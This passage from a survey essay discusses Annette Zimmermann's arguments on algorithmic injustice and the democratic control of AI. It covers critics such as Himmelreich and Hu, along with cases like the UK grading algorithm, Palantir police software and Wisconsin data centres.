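If the officer is reasonably certain that injustice explains the difference between two applicants, the disadvantaged one should get a better rate. If the officer is unsure, the lender should adopt a general rule that gives such applicants the benefit of the doubt while it gathers more information.

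Britain's experience in 2020 shows what can happen without this caution. The government cancelled final school exams during the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict grades. On the Princeton Engineering podcast, Zimmermann said that it lowered about 40% of students' grades and hit working-class students and students of colour especially hard. The algorithm relied on schools' past results, so it penalised students at rapidly improving schools for the poor results of earlier years. It had no good way to indicate that its predictions for those schools were uncertain.

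One objection is that injustice is everywhere, so officials who took this advice would never decide anything. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that speed has little value if it produces injustice on a huge scale, and that people can suspend belief and still act. A bank, for example, can approve more loans now and revise its rules later. This avoids delay, but the example assumes that the software is accurate, so the new borrowers will default more often, and some may lose their homes. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach leave open who should bear these losses. They do accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than adjusting an algorithm, which seems right for lending.

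The article also assumes that only humans can deliberate in this way, at least until AI becomes far more advanced and trustworthy. That was a safe assumption about software that produced risk scores. Language models can now discuss an applicant's circumstances and suggest options that a loan officer missed, so the case for human judgement has to rest more on who is responsible for the decision.

*Proceed with Caution* appeared in a special issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* that Zimmermann introduced with Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University. Their introduction, *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022), urges political philosophers to learn how the technology works and to avoid excessive optimism or pessimism about it. *Proceed with Caution* holds that arbitrary decisions are always wrong to some degree,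 though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman disagree in the same issue, arguing that an arbitrary decision about one person is not objectionable in itself but becomes objectionable when many institutions use the same criteria and shut the same people out everywhere.

### Human bias

People made biased decisions long before computers did. Lily Hu makes this point in the Boston Review (2024), reviewing a book by the political theorist Josh Simons. Hu does not discuss Zimmermann, but the objection applies to anyone who recommends not using AI.

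Hu's example is software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of possible child abuse to help staff decide which to investigate. Simons contrasts it with an empathetic caseworker who knows the history of racism in the welfare system. Hu replies that real caseworkers have bad days and unconscious biases, and that they have seriously harmed poor families. Replacing some of their discretion with an algorithm might make the system more just, and can also make an institution's choices easier to examine. Hu concludes that keeping an old system is as much a political choice as adopting a new one.

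Zimmermann grants that human decision-makers are "highly biased". On the Princeton Engineering podcast, they argue that automation bias adds a further danger, since an algorithm that people trust too much can spread a bias widely while hiding it. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the human alternative is better in any given case. For example, a police department that gives up its forecasting software may still send patrols to the same districts out of habit.

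The objection also applies to *Proceed with Caution*. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach defend caution partly on the ground that decision-makers are more likely to have biases that support existing injustice than biases that oppose it. Yet they rely on the same decision-makers to correct the algorithm. A loan officer with more discretion may use it to favour applicants who seem familiar. The general rule of giving disadvantaged applicants the benefit of the doubt reduces this risk because it leaves the officer less discretion. To that extent, the best remedy is a better rule, and software can apply rules too. The case for not using AI is therefore strongest where the tool has a bad purpose, while for tools with a good purpose it depends on how they compare with whatever would replace them.

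### Catastrophe and present harms

The 2020 essay *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice* begins with warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim call these "legitimate long-term worries" in the opening, which beSpacific reproduced. They object to "placing them center stage" because they think this distracts from what AI is already doing in courts, hospitals and welfare offices.

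In *How to really democratize AI*, a later article for the Berlin journalism centre Publix, Zimmermann restates the view with a change, now arguing that enthusiasm and doom both distract from the danger that citizens will let private companies take control of AI entirely. This version is harder to defend, because many people who fear a catastrophe also fear that a few companies will make the decisions that lead to it.

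Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

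This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed supply of worry and that talk of extinction uses it up. But the experiments recorded only what people said soon after reading a few headlines. Zimmermann's complaint is also about which issues get the most attention, and a parliament or a newspaper has limited time and space even if its members or readers can worry about two things at once. The Publix article asserts that hype and doom have misdirected public officials, but gives no evidence. Testing that claim would mean studying what legislatures debate and what governments fund.

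## The case for democratic control of AI, and its critics

In their essays on harmful AI, Zimmermann argued that society must be able to reject a tool, but did not settle who would decide or how. Their first book, *Democratizing AI*, addresses that question. Manchester University Press planned it for May 2026, and booksellers such as Schweitzer later moved the date to 25 August. The book has very probably come out, since that date has passed and NEMO listed it under 2026, without calling it forthcoming, when introducing Zimmermann for the October keynote. Zimmermann wrote the long opening essay and a closing reply to six chapters by other scholars.

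### Access and control

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four aims that people call "democratizing AI": letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over its governance. These aims can conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can use and adapt the model, but no government can then recall the copies, even if the public wants it to. Seger and colleagues give governance the main role because somebody has to settle such conflicts.

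In the abstract of their re:publica talk, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) grants that people have generative AI at their fingertips but adds that this "doesn't mean it's truly in our hands". Zimmermann uses "broligarchs" for the small, mostly American group who control the leading AI companies, and considers them increasingly antidemocratic. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes the similar point that companies lease access to their systems but keep control of them. Subscribers can cancel, but they have no say in what the system will do next year or where else the company will sell it.

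The same gap can exist between countries. In *Reframing Impact*, Tang (2026), formerly Taiwan's digital minister, considers a country that has its own servers and Taiwanese chips but runs a model built and governed according to the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing. Tang thinks such a country has merely "distributed the terminals" of a central authority. Zimmermann's early work on voting rights reached a similar conclusion about individuals who have no say.

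### The argument for public control

According to the publisher's description, Zimmermann's *Democratizing AI* treats deploying AI as a political act because it shapes a future that everyone shares. Zimmermann argues that a small elite makes the decisions while the risks spread across society. She concludes that there is a deficit of democratic legitimacy, the rightful standing a decision has when the people it binds or affects had a fair say in it.

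As it stands, this argument could apply to too many decisions. When a supermarket chain closes its village shops, a few directors make a decision that affects many people, but hardly anyone thinks the public should vote on it. Zimmermann needs a reason to treat AI differently. The size of the risks could be one, but only for some tools. Zimmermann also has an argument about agenda-setting, or deciding which questions and options are considered at all.

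Zimmermann developed this argument in an online talk for the African Centre for Epistemology and Philosophy of Science in September 2024. Technology companies that once opposed regulation had begun to champion it, but they still chose which tools to release, how and when, and citizens and governments could only react afterwards. The order matters because early users come to depend on a tool. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around a tool, for example, a government that wants to withdraw it must pay to replace it. The public can still vote on what to do next, but the company's release has already ruled out the cheapest option, which was not to adopt the tool at all.

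In the Publix article, Zimmermann considers two defences of the companies. The first is that they share democratic values because they operate in democracies. Zimmermann finds this implausible, and it is a weak defence, since a company can obey a democracy's laws without a mandate from its citizens. The second is that only these companies have the knowledge, money and speed to win an "AI arms race" against undemocratic rivals. Zimmermann wants public officials to question whether Europe must join that race by building its own versions of OpenAI or Google. Raising that question does not show that the race is unreal or that losing it would be harmless. But the need for speed does not determine who should decide whether to race, since a democratic public could also choose to race.

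Zimmermann calls the underlying theory "risk-sensitive moderate proceduralism". Proceduralism is the view that a decision's legitimacy depends at least partly on how it was made. A moderate version, in the usual sense, also gives weight to results, so a decision to use AI against a minority could be illegitimate even if it was made by a fair vote. "Risk-sensitive" suggests that the public has a stronger claim to a say when the danger is greater. On this reading, a company could release a new spelling checker without public approval but would need approval before releasing software that helps the police choose suspects.

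German policing shows how the theory might apply. Several German states use law-enforcement software from the American company Palantir, including Hesse, where it is called HessenData, and Bavaria, where it is called VeRA. Zimmermann thinks these bland names hide the software's origin, and sees too little debate about whether citizens want a foreign company inside their security infrastructure, whether the software encroaches on fundamental rights, and whether there are alternatives. A proceduralist can object to adopting the software even if it helps to catch criminals. But elected state governments run these police forces, so the decision already has some democratic authority. On Zimmermann's account, it still lacks public input before officials sign the contract.

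### Four ways to shift power

The publisher's description mentions four measures, which combine pressure from governments, citizens and workers. Regulation is the most familiar. In comments that UW–Madison reproduced from a news report, Zimmermann opposed a "heavy handed blanket ban" on AI regulation by American states. They said the country relied heavily on states to protect people from harmful outputs, so a ban would remove much of the existing protection.

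Another measure is to empower "informed sub-constituencies", which presumably means smaller groups who learn about a particular decision and then help make it. This fits the re:publica talk's search for "democratic innovations" beyond voting and endless deliberation. The participatory budgeting that Zimmermann studied earlier is one possible model. If a hospital wanted to use software to rank patients for treatment, a group of patients and staff could study it and vote on whether to allow it. Choosing the group would be difficult, because future patients have as much at stake as current ones, and people who never hear of the software cannot volunteer.

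The book also proposes stronger unions for technology workers. These workers often know about a product before the public does and can delay its release by striking, so they have influence at the stage where citizens have least. The proposal extends Zimmermann's earlier argument that economic action can protect interests that a vote does not. But a union answers to its members, and well-paid engineers may care more about their shares in the company than about the people its software ranks. Employee-led groups that wanted stronger oversight also had far smaller budgets than industry leaders, who were spending tens of millions of dollars on political committees to shape AI policy, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

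The last measure is public investment in publicly owned, open-source AI, which would give schools and public offices an alternative to leasing a company's system. *AI Narrative Breakdown* doubts that this could work for large language models, because designing and producing them takes so much technical skill, organisation and energy. On this view, democratic control may be possible for small, specialised systems but is "illusory" for large ones. That seems too strong, since governments already pay for expensive and technically demanding projects such as particle accelerators. Cost limits how many public models there could be, but does not rule out public control of them.

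A bigger problem is that open-source release conflicts with control over deployment. A public body can decide democratically to publish a model, but after that anyone can deploy it for any purpose. An agency could keep the most dangerous models closed and publish the others, which would fit a risk-sensitive theory. But the agency would need a public procedure for deciding which models are too dangerous, or it would have the same power Zimmermann objects to in companies.

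### Himmelreich's objections

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, had already attacked the general call for more public participation. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections:

- the call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a demand for legitimacy;
- it duplicates existing forms of government;
- participation uses many resources, and this leads to injustice;
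- it is morally short-sighted, so the public will overlook things and create new moral problems;
- it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich does not want to leave AI to the companies, and instead proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency might, for example, have to publish its reasons for approving a tool and defend them before elected representatives.

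In 2025 Zimmermann replied to sceptics with Andrew Zeppa, Srijan Pandey and Kenneth Diao in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, a position paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They identify eight "traps", arguments against democratization that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, and explain how to resist each one. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks and conclude only that people should not dismiss it too early or for bad reasons. Even if all eight replies succeed, they only remove objections to public control, and the positive case for it has to come from the argument about legitimacy.

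#### Does AI need a democratic mandate?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine why decisions about alignment, the task of making AI act on the right values, might need democratic approval. They consider two objections to letting experts choose the values. Experts might have illegitimate authority over other people, or their choices might lead to illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion objection is more promising, but that it depends on at least four claims: that alignment can coerce an AI's users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that expert control could not prevent it.

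The first claim is doubtful for many consumer products, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's values can stop using it. The claim is much easier to defend where people have no such choice. A suspect cannot opt out of police software, and a job applicant may never learn that an employer's software rejected them. If only coercion creates a demand for legitimacy, Himmelreich's objection is strong against public control of AI in general but weak against public control of the state's use of it.

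Zimmermann can reject that condition, because their early work on the all-affected principle held that a serious effect on someone's wellbeing could entitle that person to a say even without coercion. Himmelreich's first objection therefore partly reopens the democratic boundary problem. But Zimmermann's broader standard also covers medicines and cars, which can kill people, and most countries leave the approval of medicines to expert regulators. The 2020 essay on algorithmic injustice used medicines as a model for AI. If that comparison is right, AI needs something like a medicines agency, which is closer to Himmelreich's proposal than to a citizens' vote.

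#### Is participation worth its cost?

Existing institutions might also make new forms of participation redundant, because citizens already elect legislatures that can regulate AI. Zimmermann's point about agenda-setting is a good reply to the claim that these institutions work well now, since they mostly act after an AI system is released. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they could work well, because a legislature could require approval before deployment without any citizens' panels.

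The panels would also take a lot of people's time. If a country asked 100 people to spend five days studying each new AI tool, each tool would take 500 days, and a thousand tools a year would take 500,000. People with spare time and secure jobs would find it easiest to attend, so the process could favour those who already have influence. Paying participants and choosing them by lot would reduce this unfairness but cost more. Reviewing only the 20 riskiest tools would take just 10,000 days, but whoever chose the 20 would control what the panels discussed.

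Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* observes that people often use claims about delay, complexity and cost to dismiss participation. It insists that public services and workplaces should not go through another vast change without a legitimate mandate. That is a reason to accept some delay, complexity and cost, but it does not show that direct participation provides a better mandate than an election. The case for direct participation is strongest where elected politicians have ignored a group that bears most of the risk, because a panel can then bring out information and objections that an election did not.

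#### Can the public decide well?

Himmelreich's last two objections are that a public that concentrates on AI may neglect larger problems, and that a majority may approve of a tool that harms a minority. In the Publix article, Zimmermann answers a related charge, that democracies decide badly. They admit that democratic publics can be slow, fickle, misinformed and too ready to ignore experts, especially in polarised societies, but they think control by company boards and technology elites is worse. When democracy fails, they argue, the cause is often a breakdown among the groups between citizens and the state, such as newsrooms that can no longer afford investigations, and the remedy is to repair these groups.

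The comparison with company boards leaves out Himmelreich's alternative, an expert agency that answers to an elected government. Someone who distrusts both technology executives and citizens' panels could prefer such an agency, so Zimmermann would have to show that public participation improves on it too. They have a partial answer, since experts can estimate a tool's error rate but have no special authority on how much error a society should accept, or for what purpose. This supports giving the public a say over an agency's aims and limits, but not a vote on each tool.

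The worry about minorities is a bigger problem for a pure proceduralist than for Zimmermann, whose moderate proceduralism can reject a fairly made decision if its result is bad enough. But the protection then comes from rights and the courts that enforce them, not from more participation, and Himmelreich seems to be right about this.

Another objection in the Publix article is that public control is unattainable, because a few companies have already captured AI and even many elected officials do not understand it. Zimmermann calls this a reasonable concern but fears that fatalism will be self-fulfilling, because power will stay where it is if the public stays passive. They want journalists and activists to act as "democratic intermediaries", who help a public to form by giving people the means to make informed judgements together. The intermediaries would expose deals between companies and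 public bodies, challenge the idea of an arms race, and ask who funds research, who owns data and who decides what counts as progress. They need not be neutral or have technical training. The proposal answers the complaint about ignorance better than the complaint about capture, since citizens can judge what a tool is for without understanding its code, but publicity alone does not give them the power to stop it.

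### The replies in the book and the question of ownership

The six responses come mostly from political theorists, and the contents list of *Democratizing AI* gives them these titles, some of which have subtitles omitted here:

| Respondent | Chapter |
|---|---|
| Chiara Cordelli | "AI, democracy, and the problem of collective disempowerment" |
| Ritwik Agrawal and Thomas Christiano | "Representative democracy and the harms of AI" |
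| Nadia Urbinati | "'After the revolution'?" |
| Allison Stanger | "AI governance at a crossroads" |
| Regina Kreide | "Affirmative not critical" |
| Mathias Risse | "On the variety of ways of making philosophical sense of artificial intelligence" |

In 2017, Zimmermann quoted the philosopher Christiano's warning about property and political equality. Risse directed the Harvard fellowship programme. Urbinati's subtitle refers to Zimmermann's plan to democratize agenda-setting, and Kreide's refers to the effect of AI language systems on the political public sphere. If these systems influence what citizens read and say, they could also affect the judgement of the public that is supposed to control them.

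According to the publisher, Zimmermann's reply defends risk-sensitive moderate proceduralism but acknowledges a need for broader structural reforms. The book treats capitalism, inequality and "democratic fatigue" as deeper obstacles. The reply's concession matters because three of the four measures do not change who owns the companies. A critic could argue that rich owners will use their money to weaken regulation, resist unions and influence any panels the state sets up, so reform will fail unless ownership changes first.

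Private companies make most medicines, and regulators still keep unsafe ones off the market, so democratic control is possible without public ownership. Public ownership does not guarantee that control, because a state could use its own police software in secret as easily as it can use a company's. Ownership matters most when companies are rich enough to shape the rules that bind them, and the spending Brookings describes suggests this is a real danger in AI.

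### Data centres in Wisconsin

Zimmermann has applied these arguments to data centres planned in their own state. The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Madison, reported on plans for three large data centres that would be part of Stargate, a $500 billion project led by OpenAI and SoftBank. Zimmermann told the paper that building on or near tribal lands could damage the surrounding area, and that politicians and the technology industry were too entangled. Zimmermann also saw a legitimacy deficit, because few people knew what citizens thought about such rapid development.

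In *Annette Zimmermann on AI data centers, jobs and the economy*, an interview for PBS Wisconsin, McCauley (2025) asked whether the new jobs from the data centres would outweigh those lost to automation. Zimmermann thought this very hard to predict but saw promise for a region especially worried about automation. They suspected that companies were offering secure jobs that do not require a PhD partly to win political support. Zimmermann said the move could be a "win-win", but that nobody could count on the companies to act ethically while their power was largely unchecked.

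Public opinion has since become clearer. In a Marquette Law School poll cited in UpNorthNews' *The WI Legislature failed to improve data center oversight*, 70% of respondents said that data centres bring more costs than benefits. Rural residents and environmental groups formed a coalition to demand regulation, and some went to court for more transparency, according to Route Fifty's *Rural Wisconsin has become a hotspot for data centers* (2026). Yet the Wisconsin legislature deadlocked. *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*, an analysis by the law firm Husch Blackwell, counts four major bills that failed in a single session, on matters including electricity costs, environmental standards and non-disclosure agreements.

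This is evidence that existing representative institutions are not enough, but it does not clearly support citizens' panels, because the public had already formed an opinion and the legislature failed to act on it. A panel that could only advise would probably have met the same deadlock. Local government has been more effective in some places, and Brookings reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects across the United States.

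Zimmermann and Himmelreich could most easily agree about secrecy. The Center for Water Policy at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee notes that several Wisconsin communities came under scrutiny for signing non-disclosure agreements with data-centre companies. The center has drafted a model law that would require disclosure of water and electricity use. Such a law would improve ordinary administration, as Himmelreich wants, and let residents object before officials make a deal, as Zimmermann wants in the case of Palantir.

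They would be more likely to disagree about giving residents a binding vote. The people nearest a data centre are heavily affected by its use of land and water, so the all-affected principle gives them a strong claim to a say. But if they refuse, the company can move the project to a place where people have less power to resist. Zimmermann pointed to Uruguay, where people protested over the lack of clean water during the 2023 drought and Google's data-centre plans were part of the dispute. A vote in Wisconsin would not protect people in Uruguay. It would also give Wisconsin residents no say over which AI tools the company runs or releases, the decision Zimmermann most wants the public to control.
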